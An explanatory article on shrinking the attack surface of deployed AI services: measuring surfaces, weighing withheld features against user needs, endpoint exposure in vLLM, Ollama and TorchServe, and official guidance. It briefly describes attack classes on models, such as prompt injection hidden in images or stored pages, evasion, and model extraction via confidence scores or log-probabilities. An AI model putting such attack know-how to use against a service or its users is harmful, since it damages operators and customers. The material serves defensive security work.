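# Minimising the attack surface of deployed AI systems: which features, endpoints and input formats can be safely withheld

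## Attack surfaces and the parts of a deployed AI system

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of ways an outsider can send data to it, receive data from it or invoke its functions. Engineers can make a system safer by finding and repairing its faults, or by reducing its attack surface so that outsiders can reach fewer of the faults that remain. Reducing the surface also helps against faults that nobody has found yet. The drawback is that removing a function usually takes it away from people who use it.

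A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software that serves it to users. Its attack surface extends beyond the chat window. Companies that host language models usually also offer a programming interface that lets customers send settings, images and documents, and sometimes returns numbers about the answer as well as the answer itself. An operator can withhold any of these features from a class of users, which means blocking their access to it rather than just leaving it undocumented. Whether this helps depends on what the feature gave an attacker and whether a substitute route, meaning another feature that is still open, gives the same thing.

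### The path of one request

Take a generic service, a hosted model to which a customer sends a photograph and a question about it.

The request arrives at an endpoint, an address where a program accepts requests. Anyone who can reach the address over the network can send bytes to it, even without an account, and even a refusal confirms that a server is there. One machine often has several endpoints. One returns answers, another may report whether the service is running, and another may load a new model.

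The next part is authentication, where the customer sends a secret key and receives either access or an error. In principle, only account holders can reach anything beyond this point, but that excludes very few people if anyone can open an account in a minute.

The photograph then goes to a decoder, the software that turns a file's bytes into the pixels, sound or text that the model receives. The sender controls every byte of the file and normally gets nothing back from this step except an error message or a delay. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in production, describes the threats to an image upload on a photo-sharing site, including two that don't involve the model: floods of very large images that overwhelm the service, and malicious code inside an image that runs because of a bug in the file parser.

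Preprocessing resizes the picture to suit the model and splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It often also adds the operator's instructions to the customer's text. The outsider sends nothing new at this step and receives nothing directly from it, but can try to infer how it works. According to *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), even knowing the shape of the input data is useful to an attacker.

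The model receives whatever came through the earlier steps. Settings from the request, such as a limit on the answer's length, also take effect around this point. The service then sends the outsider the answer and any other output fields, such as the number of tokens used or the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. Finally, the service writes a record containing the outsider's text to its log. The outsider gets nothing back from the log unless customers can download their own history, but if the operator later trains on logged conversations, the outsider's text can influence the next model.

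### What attackers want and what they know

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes the model produce a wrong output, for instance by adding faint noise to a violent picture so that a moderation model passes it as harmless. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to estimate the model's parameters or to train an imitation. Attackers may also target the training data, either to establish whether it included a particular record (membership inference) or to reconstruct records from the model's behaviour (model inversion).

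Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The attacker hides instructions in material that the operator meant as data, for example as small print in an uploaded image. An attacker who wants to run code on the server usually needs a flaw in ordinary software, such as the decoder, and may then reach the model's weights and other customers' files. A denial-of-service attack makes the system unusable for everyone else, either through a flood of requests or through inputs that require unusually large amounts of computation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks using such inputs energy-latency attacks and notes that they require only the ability to query the model.

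NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, while older cybersecurity catalogues cover attacks on the hosting platform. An operator deciding whether to accept image files has to consider both, because an image file can carry either kind of attack.

The difficulty of an attack depends a good deal on what the attacker knows, which NCSC describes as a scale. At the "open box" end, the attacker has complete information about the model's architecture and weights, the numbers it learned in training. At the "closed box" end, the attacker can only query the model and view its decision. In an evasion attack, for example, an attacker who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an image will move the model's output most. An attacker who lacks the weights but sees a confidence score in every reply can still make a change, query again and keep whatever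 helped. If the reply contains only a final label, each query yields much less information, so the search takes longer but is still possible.

An operator controls only part of the attack surface. If attackers learn that a service runs a variant of a published model, they can develop their method on the published model and then try it on the service. Withholding an output field does little to prevent this.

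### Vulnerability, attack and threat model

A system's attack surface is its exposure to attack, though people often mistakenly use the term to mean its weaknesses. Microsoft's *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* illustrates the difference with banks. Robbers will always be interested in banks, but that doesn't mean every bank has a flaw that lets robbers in.

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) adopts separate definitions of vulnerability, attack and threat. A vulnerability is an error or weakness in a system's design, implementation or operation. An attack is the means of exploiting a vulnerability, and a threat is an adversary with the motive and ability to do so. A threat model therefore sets out the defender's assumptions about who these adversaries are, what they want and what they can do. The paper also formally defines vulnerable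 behaviour as Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend), where Beh(Actual) is the set of everything the system can do and Beh(Intend) is the set of everything its designers meant it to do.

Howard and colleagues use a Microsoft security bulletin of February 2002 as their worked example. The Windows component that displayed web pages failed to check the length of embedded objects, so an object longer than 512 bytes could run as code on the victim's machine. They describe two attacks on this one vulnerability, one through the browser and one through the mail program, which used the same component to display formatted messages. Blocking the browser route alone would have left the mail route open, whereas fixing the length check closes both. Many of the choices that operators of AI services face are likewise between blocking one route to a flaw and fixing the flaw itself.

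### Measuring the surface

Michael Howard at Microsoft made the first attempt to measure attack surface as a number. He listed 17 kinds of feature that attackers of Windows tended to use, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, and later expanded the list to 20 with Pincus and Wing. Each instance of a feature gets a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights. An open socket counts 1.0, while a named pipe counts 0.8 because it is harder to reach from the internet. Following Microsoft's checklists for locking down a server reduced the score of Windows NT 4.0 with its web server from 598.3 to 395.4, and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1.

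These scores partly fit what happened, since the Code Red worm did not affect machines in the locked-down configurations. Windows 2000 came with its web server switched on, and many people whose machines caught Code Red or Nimda, including one of the paper's three authors, had no idea they were running one. But this support is anecdotal, and Howard chose the weights by judgement. The paper warns against reading much into the total. A system with many open sockets and no weak file permissions can score the same as one with no open sockets and many weak file permissions. Scores are also comparable only between similar systems under the same threat model, so they can't be used to rank Windows against Linux.

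Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, put the idea on a more general footing. Their chapter *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* defines the surface, relative to a given environment, as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of entry and exit points, the methods (pieces of program code) that receive data from the environment or send data to it. Methods that get the outsider's data second-hand count too, so an image decoder belongs to M although no customer calls it directly.
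- C is the set of channels, such as network sockets, through which outsiders connect.
- I is the set of untrusted data items: files, database records and other stored data through which an outsider can pass data to the system or get data from it.

Each resource then counts according to its damage potential, the harm an attacker can do by using it, divided by the effort of obtaining the access rights that its use requires. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege with which it runs, a channel's on its protocol, a data item's on its type. The measure is three sums, one each for methods, channels and data:

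⟨ Σ damage(m)/effort(m), Σ damage(c)/effort(c), Σ damage(i)/effort(i) ⟩

The table below uses a toy service as an example. The service has three endpoints, which return answers, report status and load a new model from a file. The values are invented, and the table omits second-hand methods, such as decoders, for brevity.

| Resource | Kind | Damage potential | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
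| Answer endpoint | method | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Status endpoint | method | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model-loading endpoint | method | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Public port | channel | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second port, for model loading only | channel | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Uploaded model files | data | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Downloadable usage history | data | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The sums are ⟨8, 4, 3.5⟩. If the operator removes the model-loading endpoint, the second port and the uploaded files are no longer needed and are removed too, which leaves ⟨3, 2, 0.5⟩. Removing the status endpoint instead leaves ⟨7, 4, 3.5⟩. Both decisions remove one of the three endpoints, so they would look equal if the operator only counted endpoints.

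Suppose the operator keeps model loading but restricts its endpoint and files to administrators, raising the effort from 2 to 10. This gives ⟨4, 4, 1.1⟩. The restriction achieves most of the benefit of removal in the first and third sums but none in the second, because the extra port still accepts connections. Restricting access changes the weights but not the sets M, C and I. Removal shrinks the sets, and for that case the chapter proves that if one of two otherwise equal systems exposes every resource the other does and at least one more, the set of potential attacks on it is strictly larger.

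Removing a function takes it out of an outsider's reach, whereas filtering and monitoring leave it reachable. In Howard and colleagues' terms, turning off macros in a document program eliminates a function that executes data, while validating input narrows the conditions under which a function runs. A service that refuses images has no image decoder for an outsider to reach, but one that rejects only oversized images still runs its decoder on the rest, and the size check is itself code that handles the attacker's file. Monitoring lets the request run and gives the operator a record of it, which the operator may use to slow down or suspend the account. All of these measures can be worth having, and official guidance recommends limits on outputs and monitoring together.

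### The prompt field

The measure has a serious limit for language models. The text field is part of the required functionality (what the service must do for its intended users), so the operator cannot remove it. It also accepts nearly any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms.

Almost none of this shows up in the sums. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* counts stored data items separately but not the data that an outsider passes directly to a method, because it treats the entry point as already covering that data. A prompt is passed this way, so the answer endpoint in the toy service contributes 2 whether it accepts a single digit or ten pages of prose, provided that the privilege and access rights are the same. Howard and colleagues had noticed that their own scores similarly counted a socket carrying several complex protocols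 no higher than a socket carrying one. Heumann, Keller and Tuerpe (2010) thought the whole approach was perhaps slightly tailored to network hosts and their services, which are fairly different from a chat model.

The theorem does not help much here either. It defines a potential attack as any run of the system in which data passes between the system and its environment, so every customer question is one. Withholding the model-loading endpoint makes that set smaller, but the theorem does not show how many of the attacks removed would have succeeded. The measure also deliberately excludes the attacker's skill and resources, so it is the same whether or not the attacker has a copy of the weights.

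Filtering the prompt field is harder than filtering older kinds of input. Web developers can neutralise hostile database commands because those commands have a fixed grammar, which natural language lacks. NCSC accepts that limits on what users may enter cannot eliminate prompt injection. The operator can still reduce the damage an injected prompt could do by restricting what the model can reach. NIST describes language models connected to corporate databases, and others that browse the web or use a command line. A model without any of these may be just as easy to mislead, but an attacker has less to gain from misleading it. *Security and Privacy* goes further and advises that a natural-language interface which can take actions should probably never receive untrusted input.

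## When a feature can be safely withheld

Suppose a company runs a customer-support chatbot that answers typed questions. The model behind it can also read images, which nobody planned to use, and the company has to decide whether to leave that ability open. The argument for withholding it has four premises:

1. The intended users do not need the feature.
2. No substitute route gives attackers the same thing at a similar cost.
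3. Attackers lose more from the removal than legitimate users do.
4. The operator enforces the removal, so that requests for the feature fail.

If nobody needs the feature, what users and attackers would lose from its removal is easy to compare. Usually a few people do need it, so need is a matter of degree and the decision depends on that comparison. Whether attackers have a substitute and whether the restriction can be enforced are closer to pass-or-fail tests. If attackers have an equally easy alternative, or can still call the feature, withholding it takes something from users without hindering attackers.

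### Finding out what users need

Operators often don't know what their users need, and usage figures can overstate or understate a feature's value. Software may call a function on every visit without benefiting anyone. A function that only one customer in a thousand uses may be the reason that customer signed up. Average usage could make speech input on a support chatbot look unnecessary, even if someone who can't type has no other way to use it.

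One way to test whether a feature can be safely withheld is to remove it and see what breaks. Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017), in *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, did this with web browsers, which give every website access to many functions, from changing the text on a page to making a phone vibrate. They sorted 1,392 functions in Firefox into 74 standards, each a published group of related functions. Deleting a function would crash any page whose code calls it, even if the page hardly needs the result, so their browser extension replaced each blocked function with a stand-in that accepts any instruction and does nothing.

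For each standard they drew up to 40 sites at random from those that used it among the 10,000 most popular on the web. Two students, working independently, spent a minute doing whatever a visitor might do there, such as searching for a product and starting to pay for it. They then tried to do the same with the standard blocked. A site counted as broken only if the student could no longer complete the tasks. The two agreed about 97% of the time, over more than 500 hours of testing. The estimate for the whole web is then

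break rate = (share of tested sites that broke) × (share of the 10,000 sites that use the standard).

For more than 60% of the standards, blocking that standard alone had no noticeable effect. Sites never used some of them, and used others in ways that visitors don't see. For example, a blog may use a drawing function to identify returning visitors, and blocking that function doesn't change how the blog reads. At the other extreme, blocking the basic standard for changing a page's text and appearance broke an estimated 69% of sites.

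Snyder and colleagues count only the visitor's needs in this design, so they score the blog owner's loss of reader tracking as zero. An AI operator also has to decide whose needs count, preferably by writing down the required functionality before looking at the feature list, because almost any feature looks necessary to the team that built it.

In *Less is More*, Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis took the opposite approach, recording what people use and removing the rest. They studied four web applications, including WordPress and MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. They turned 46 online tutorials into 302 automated tests and added a program that followed every link, another that clicked and typed at random for 12 hours per type of user, and a scanner that sent hostile requests. A profiler recorded which code ran on the server. They then deleted code that had never run, removing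 only whole files in one version and single functions as well in another. They left placeholders that would shut the application down and log the event if anything called the missing code.

The slimmer applications were checked by rerunning the same tutorials and random clicks used to decide what to keep, which is weak evidence that they work for real customers. A customer who does something no tutorial covers would be the first to discover a gap. The browser study provides stronger evidence because people judged whether they could finish a task, but its testers never logged in, so they didn't test features such as messaging and video chat. Paying customers of an AI service are nearly always logged in, and the disputed features tend to be advanced.

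### Substitute routes

Even if no user misses the feature, an attacker may not miss it either. Let *c* be the cost of the cheapest attack that uses the feature and *s* the cost of the cheapest attack that doesn't. While the feature is open, a sensible attacker pays whichever is lower, min(*c*, *s*). Once the operator withholds it, the attacker pays *s*. The gain from withholding is therefore

*s* − min(*c*, *s*),

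which is zero whenever *s* ≤ *c*. If an attack takes 2,000 queries with a feature and 50,000 without it (invented figures), withholding adds 48,000 queries. If another open feature allows the attack in 1,500, it adds nothing, however alarming the original attack looked. An operator may stop returning log-probabilities, for example, but still let customers adjust the model's scores for chosen tokens, from which an attacker can work out much the same numbers.

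Some attackers of ordinary software string together fragments of code that the program already contains, known as gadgets, instead of bringing their own code. Researchers who strip unused code from programs often report the drop in the number of gadgets as a security gain. *Is Less Really More?* (2019) argues that even a steep drop means little unless the removed gadgets were critical to an attack and no equivalents remain. Removing code can also introduce new gadgets that are more useful to attackers than the old ones.

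The same objection applies to one result in *Less is More*. Amin Azad and colleagues searched their applications' external packages for six sets of ready-made gadgets from a public list. Deleting whole files removed four of the six, and deleting single functions removed all six. Removing all six would have stopped an attacker relying only on that list, but the count doesn't show whether a patient attacker could have assembled something new from the remaining code.

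Some attacks need only the model's output, as NCSC concedes, so a sceptic could go further and argue that AI services always leave attackers a substitute. But the premise is about how much the substitute costs. One that takes many more queries costs more money and leaves more evidence, and an operator who watches for unusual volumes of traffic is more likely to notice it. This reply fails for attacks where one successful attempt is enough, such as a prompt injection.

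Removing a feature can also create a new weakness if software that relies on it carries on without an error. Snyder and colleagues left one browser standard unblocked because it includes a function that websites use to generate random values for security. Their stand-in for that function would have returned an empty value, and a site might have carried on with no protection. A chatbot service could create a similar problem by discarding an image without warning and answering from the accompanying text. A customer's program that uses the service to check whether a photograph is safe to publish would then receive a confident answer about a photograph the model never received. Rejecting the whole request with an error avoids this.

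### Weighing the two losses

The comparison is between broken tasks for users and extra effort for attackers, which are measured in different units. The users' loss is certain, but the attackers' loss depends on flaws that nobody may ever find. Snyder and colleagues estimated the risk of each standard from its past vulnerabilities, the published academic attacks that used it, and the amount of browser code that existed only to support it. To count past vulnerabilities, they reviewed 1,554 Firefox entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and traced 175 of them to 39 of the 74 standards.

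How many sites needed a standard had little to do with how risky it was. Fewer than 1% of sites needed WebGL, which gives pages access to the graphics hardware, yet it accounted for 22 serious vulnerabilities. About a third of sites needed the standard that lets a page respond to clicks and mouse movements, and it accounted for none. The study then tested the effect of blocking two sets of standards on 330 sites.

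| Profile | Standards blocked | Past vulnerabilities avoided | Popular sites broken | Less popular sites broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 15 | 89 (52.0%) | 7.14% | 3.87% |
| Aggressive | 45 | 123 (71.9%) | 15.71% | 11.61% |

(The paper's text gives 42 standards for the aggressive profile, where its table has 45.)

The returns diminish quickly, so choosing which features to withhold matters much more than withholding as many as possible. The conservative profile avoids about 12 past vulnerabilities for each percentage point of popular sites that it breaks. Moving to the aggressive profile avoids another 34 vulnerabilities but breaks a further 8.6% of popular sites, or about 4 vulnerabilities per point. For comparison, NoScript, an extension that by default blocks all scripts from sites not on its allowlist, broke more than 40% of sites in the same tests.

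The results for web applications are similar but less certain. Amin Azad and colleagues traced 69 serious vulnerabilities to the code responsible. Deleting files cut the code by 33.1% on average, and deleting both files and functions cut it by 46.8%. They report removing up to 60% of the vulnerabilities in their introduction but up to half in their discussion of limitations, and both figures are best cases. In *Minimalist*, Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues later worked out what to delete by analysing the code without running it. They cut the size of four applications by 18% on average and removed 38% of 45 more recent vulnerabilities. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but the lower one is probably the safer guide for an operator who can't observe everything that customers do.

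Much of the deleted code was code that no one had consciously decided to offer. In one version of phpMyAdmin, a database management tool, the deletions removed 26% of the application's own code and 88% of the code in its third-party packages, eliminating 38 of the 45 packages entirely. Some were testing tools that the developers had shipped by accident. PHPUnit, a package of this kind, had a known flaw that let attackers run code on a badly configured server. Users lose nothing when such code is removed, so an operator can sensibly start there before debating features that customers like.

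Both studies use counts of old vulnerabilities to predict new ones. This has some justification, since code with a long record of faults may be hard to write correctly, and Snyder and colleagues cite research in which repairs introduced nearly as many bugs as they fixed. But the counts can overstate the benefit of removing a feature. Five of the vulnerabilities in the MediaWiki sample required file uploads, which MediaWiki switches off by default, so deleting the upload code would have changed little for many sites. Neither study tested the reduced system against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes method to suit it.

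The analogy with browsers fits some features of AI services better than others. An image decoder or a model-loading endpoint is a separate piece of code with its own faults, much like a browser standard. But a confidence score can help an attacker even if it contains no bug, so it would look harmless in a catalogue of past vulnerabilities. For features like that, the benefit to attackers has to be measured by running the attack with and without the feature. The users' side of the comparison carries over more easily, since an operator could switch a feature off for a sample of consenting customers and count the tasks they can no longer finish.

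### Enforcement and the charge of obscurity

Attackers can guess undocumented addresses and parameter names, and even switching a feature off may not stop them. Amin Azad and colleagues mention an attack on a WordPress plugin that worked on sites whose owners had disabled the plugin. It worked because the plugin's code was still on the server, so deleting the code would have stopped it.

*Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for the UK government, uses a text-only support chatbot as an example and suggests either guardrails or blocking at the programming interface to enforce that limit. If the guardrail is only an instruction telling the model to ignore pictures, it is much weaker than blocking, because the service still decodes every picture and the model still takes in any text hidden inside it. A rule that rejects requests containing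 images before they reach the decoder prevents both. That rule needs to cover every route into the service, including any older version of the interface that a few customers still use.

A common objection to withholding features is that it amounts to security through obscurity. The objection goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Systems that rely on a secret design tend to fail badly, because designs leak and outsiders can't find mistakes in something they can't inspect.

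Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a security measure should still work if the operator announces it. Removing a feature meets this test, but hiding it and relying on nobody finding it does not. An attacker who knows exactly what a deleted endpoint did still can't call it, whereas announcing an unlisted endpoint gives it away. Rounding a confidence score also passes, in the sense that knowing about the rounding doesn't restore the missing digits, although the attacker may be able to estimate them from many queries.

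Kerckhoffs's principle also allows an operator to keep a model's weights secret, since a defender may have a key. Weights make a rather bad key, though. Kerckhoffs wanted keys that their users could change at will, but replacing a model's weights requires more training, and every answer from a service reveals a little information about them. Some official advice does rely on obscurity in the ordinary sense, such as the NCSC's suggestion to weigh the risks before revealing which published model a service builds on. Withholding the model's name may slow attackers down, but an operator shouldn't count on it staying secret.

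A stronger objection to withholding detailed output is that defenders need it too. It lets customers see that a system has started to misbehave, and lets outside researchers find weaknesses before criminals do. NCSC acknowledges that the same information helps both attackers and defenders. Withholding it from everyone would protect the model but leave its faults undiscovered for longer, which is one reason to consider measures short of full removal.

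### Options short of removal

An operator can leave a feature off by default and let users who need it turn it on. Snyder and colleagues tried this with their aggressive profile of blocked standards. YouTube needed three of them back before videos played properly, Google's document editor needed two, and Google Maps needed one, so around 40 stayed off in each case. Finding which standards to restore took repeated trials and a close reading of logs, which they thought most people could not do. They proposed that ordinary users subscribe to lists kept by experts, as users of ad blockers do.

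A setting that customers control can protect them from third parties, but it doesn't protect the operator from a customer who is attacking the system. A browser user wants protection from untrusted websites and has no reason to undo it. A customer of an AI service, however, may be the attacker, and would then turn on whatever the attack requires.

A provider can keep a feature but make its output less precise. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) asks whether an end user needs a model's confidence to multiple decimal places, or whether a simple classification would do, with the detailed figures kept for internal audit. It also suggests showing results on a dashboard but restricting access by program, which makes an automated attack much slower and hardly affects a person reading the screen. The NCSC notes that a plain summary can help honest users, who may spot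 a malfunction more easily in a chart than in a column of raw values. A dashboard suits a bank clerk checking fraud alerts, but it is of little use to a developer whose software has to call the model directly.

Rate limiting keeps a feature available and restricts how often anyone can use it. It works best against attacks that need many queries, but it also inconveniences legitimate customers with heavy workloads. Attackers can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, so its effectiveness depends on how hard accounts are to get. A single limit shared by all users would let one attacker use up other people's share.

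Role-based access gives different people different features. NCSC distinguishes a standard user who queries the system, an engineer who services it and an administrator who diagnoses errors, each of whom needs a different level of detail. *Role Models*, by Amin Azad and Nikiforakis, applies the idea to deleting code. A web application may serve thousands of people with different needs, so a single slimmed-down version has to keep whatever any of them uses. Separate versions for visitors and administrators can each omit much more. An attacker then has to take over an administrator's account to reach its functions, which is usually harder than opening an ordinary account.

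Where customers have no natural roles, the operator can ask them to prove who they are. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, offers people who verify their identity wider use of its models for security work that the standard safeguards might block. Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software, so removing this ability for everyone would considerably hamper defenders. Verification excludes attackers who won't give a real name and makes it easier to hold those who do to account. It doesn't stop someone using a stolen account or a malicious employee of a respectable company, and it shuts out honest researchers who lack the right documents.

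The last option is a restricted mode that users choose for themselves. OpenAI introduced one for ChatGPT in February 2026 called Lockdown Mode, a name Apple already used for a similar setting on its phones. It is meant to protect people at unusual risk, such as executives and security staff, from prompt injections that try to send their data to an outsider. The mode disables some tools and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. A stored page can still contain hidden instructions that the model may follow, but the attacker loses an easy way to get the data out.

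Such a mode largely avoids having to guess what people need, because those who would miss the features can leave it off. But it protects only people who recognise that they are at risk. It also does not shrink the operator's own attack surface, since the live tools have to keep running for everyone else.

### Official guidance and legal duties

Official texts broadly agree with this reasoning but differ in how much they require. NCSC's principle 3.1 has the clearest rule for outputs, which is that the model should provide only the required output or prediction unless another process or the end user needs more. It reserves detailed output for trusted roles such as maintainers and developers. Users who need some transparency but aren't fully trusted might get summaries or less accurate values, or be limited to less frequent queries. It also says the most secure configuration should ideally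 be built in as the only option. If a system needs several options, the default should be broadly secure against common threats.

Under Provision 3.1.2 of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers "shall manage the security risks" of models with superfluous functions, such as a multimodal model in a system that uses only one kind of input. "Shall" marks a requirement, but the Code as a whole is voluntary. Developers can also manage a risk without removing its source, and another provision lets operators take the cost of controls into account. The Code is stricter about an AI system's access to other systems, which must be limited to the permissions its function requires. It also requires programming interfaces to have controls against attack, such as limits on how often customers can call the model.

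The implementation guide turns this into questions an operator can ask about a particular product. Under provision 2.1, Sotiropoulos asks the provider of a large model to check that its business case requires advanced multimodal abilities, and asks the builder of a simple summarising tool whether it needs a large language model. Features are easier to withhold at this early stage because no customer depends on them yet. For a model already in use, he recommends considering what attackers could do with functions the product doesn't use, for instance by sending images to a system meant for text. His remedies include a separate programming interface for customers who only want text, and a set of specific voices instead of voice cloning, which keeps speech output while withholding the part most useful to impersonators.

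General security rules took the same position before language models became common. SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, includes a control called least functionality (CM-7). It requires an organisation to list the capabilities that are essential to its mission, configure the system to provide only those, and prohibit or restrict the functions, ports, protocols and services that it names as unnecessary. An enhancement adds periodic reviews, which matter for AI services because a supplier's update can add an ability that nobody asked for. The UK Code similarly requires a new assessment of the risks whenever a new setting appears.

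The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software sold on the EU market, to design, develop and produce them so as to "limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces". How far this duty goes depends on the manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks, so the Act doesn't ban any particular feature. Under the text the EU adopted in 2024, the main requirements, including the one on attack surfaces, apply from 11 December 2027, and duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents apply from 11 September 2026.

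A model that customers reach only over the internet is not automatically such a product. But the Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designs, or has designed under its responsibility, if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The duty would therefore probably cover both a voice assistant and the maker's own hosted model sold with it, but might not cover the same model offered only as an online service.

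## Which endpoints the public can reach

Software for serving a model typically opens other endpoints besides the one that returns answers. These are often the easiest part of the attack surface to withhold, because customers have no reason to call them.

vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, has several dozen endpoints, listed in vLLM's *Security*, a page of its documentation. Nearly all of them belong to one of four types.

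| Type | What it does | Who needs it | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Returns answers, scores or classifications | Customers | Use the hardware for free, or attack the model through its inputs and outputs |
| Model management | Loads, deletes, copies or updates models, or pauses the service | Administrators and their deployment scripts | Replace, delete or copy the model, or stop the service |
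| Debugging | Shows the configuration, clears temporary storage, calls internal functions | Developers, on a test machine | Read the configuration, disrupt the service or call those internal functions |
| Metrics and health | Reports the load, the software version and whether the service is running | Monitoring software | Learn which known flaws apply and when the machine is busiest |

Metrics endpoints do the least damage, since an outsider can read them but can send almost nothing through them. Management endpoints are probably the most dangerous of those operators leave on in normal use. Some model files can contain code, so permission to load a model may amount to permission to run programs on the server.

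### Reachable, documented and authorised

An endpoint is reachable if an outsider can cause a request to arrive there. It is documented if the operator or the software's makers have published its address, and it requires authorisation if the server checks the caller's permission before acting. The attack surface includes all reachable endpoints and no others, whether or not they are documented or require authorisation.

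Operators can easily mistake an open endpoint for a protected one. An operator of vLLM can require customers to send an API key with each request, but the key protects only endpoints whose paths start with certain prefixes. The documented endpoint /invocations is outside that range and returns the same answers as the protected endpoints without a key.

Operators may also be unaware of undocumented endpoints on their own servers. vLLM accepts plugins that can add endpoints at any address and even take over an address that vLLM already uses. vLLM's own documentation does not list these additions. The developers recommend checking the list of active addresses after the server starts.

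The public may be able to reach an internal endpoint even when a firewall blocks every direct connection to it. Suppose a service downloads pictures from links that customers send. A customer could send a link to an address inside the company's network, which the server can contact but outsiders can't contact directly. This is called server-side request forgery. vLLM lets operators restrict downloads to an allowlist of domains and refuse redirects, which could otherwise lead from a permitted domain to a forbidden one. If customers can upload pictures just as easily, the operator could refuse links altogether.

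The intermediary can also be a person's browser. *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes such a flaw in Ray, a system for spreading AI workloads over many machines. A developer running Ray only had to visit a malicious website, which could then use the browser to run code through Ray. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited, as Saglam (2026) reported for Ray's developer, Anyscale, in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. The flaw had been fixed in Ray nine months earlier. Keeping an endpoint off the internet may therefore not be enough if a program that can reach it will pass on requests from outside.

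If anyone can open a trial account with almost no effort, an operator should treat every endpoint that account can call as public. A list of endpoints "open to the public" might leave these out because they are behind a login and trial users are authorised to call them.

### Counting exposed servers

Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own computer. By default it accepts connections only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the network. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports that the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys looked for hosts exposed this way for 293 days and made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30% of the exposed hosts were in China (The Hacker News, 2026).

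The total of 175,000 counts every server seen over the course of the study, not the number open at any one time. About 36% of the hosts, or some 63,000, appeared in only one observation. A core of about 23,000 hosts produced nearly 76% of all observations, so 23,000 is a better guide to how many servers an attacker could count on finding. Many hosts were on home or telecom networks, where addresses often change, so the study may also have counted some machines more than once.

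Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (September 2025) found a much smaller number, 1,139 exposed servers, by a different method. Cisco's researchers searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, for signs of Ollama, then sent each server a trivial question to see whether it would answer without a key. Of the exposed servers, 214 answered with a working model. The other 80% or so had no model running, though an outsider might have been able to upload one.

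Cisco's count misses servers that Shodan had not indexed and most of those that used an unusual port or disguised their replies. It may also include some false matches. Cisco treated a reply from Uvicorn, a web server for Python programs, as supporting evidence that a host ran Ollama, but plenty of unrelated software also uses Uvicorn.

Later figures are larger but harder to check. In discussing a flaw in Ollama's model-management endpoints that could leak the contents of the server's memory, a 2026 bulletin from Borecraft cites an estimate by the security company Cyera of about 300,000 exposed Ollama servers. Ollama had already fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1 but had not marked the update as a security release, so owners had little reason to install it quickly. Without knowing how Cyera counted the servers, we cannot tell whether exposure has grown since the SentinelOne study.

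Any such count includes some honeypots, which are fake servers that security researchers set up to record what attackers do. A convincing one looks like a real server to a scanner. The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on fake AI servers between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). GreyNoise thought most of this activity was reconnaissance. The sessions confirm that people look for exposed servers, but they don't show how many people do, since one attacker can open thousands of sessions, or whether any real owner was harmed.

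A scan also can't establish whether a server holds anything of value, because finding out would usually mean reading a stranger's files. SentinelLABS reports that over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, the ability of a model to request actions from other software. Ollama advertises this ability when the model supports it, and the calling program normally carries out the requested action, so the figure doesn't show how many owners had connected the model to anything. SentinelLABS therefore probably overstates the danger when it treats tool calling as a sign that the hosts can execute code and reach external systems. The study could not classify the network of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method, which makes it difficult to warn their owners.

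The scans do show a weakness of Ollama's safe default. Owners may change the setting just to use the model from a phone or a second computer, but doing so also opens the management endpoints, which they may not want to use remotely. Separate ports for inference and management would let them open only the inference port.

### Three endpoints the public did not need

TorchServe, which Meta and Amazon maintained for serving models built with the PyTorch library, had separate ports for inference, management and metrics. In October 2023 Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, reported that the default configuration accepted management requests from any address, with no login, although the documentation said that only programs on the same machine could reach the management port by default. An outsider could tell the server to fetch a model from any website, and code in the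 model would then run on the server.

Oligo Security reported finding tens of thousands of exposed internet addresses, many belonging to Fortune 500 companies. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023) lists versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.1 as affected by the fault in fetching models. Meta changed the default so that the management port accepted only local connections, whereas version 0.8.2 just added a warning about where models came from.

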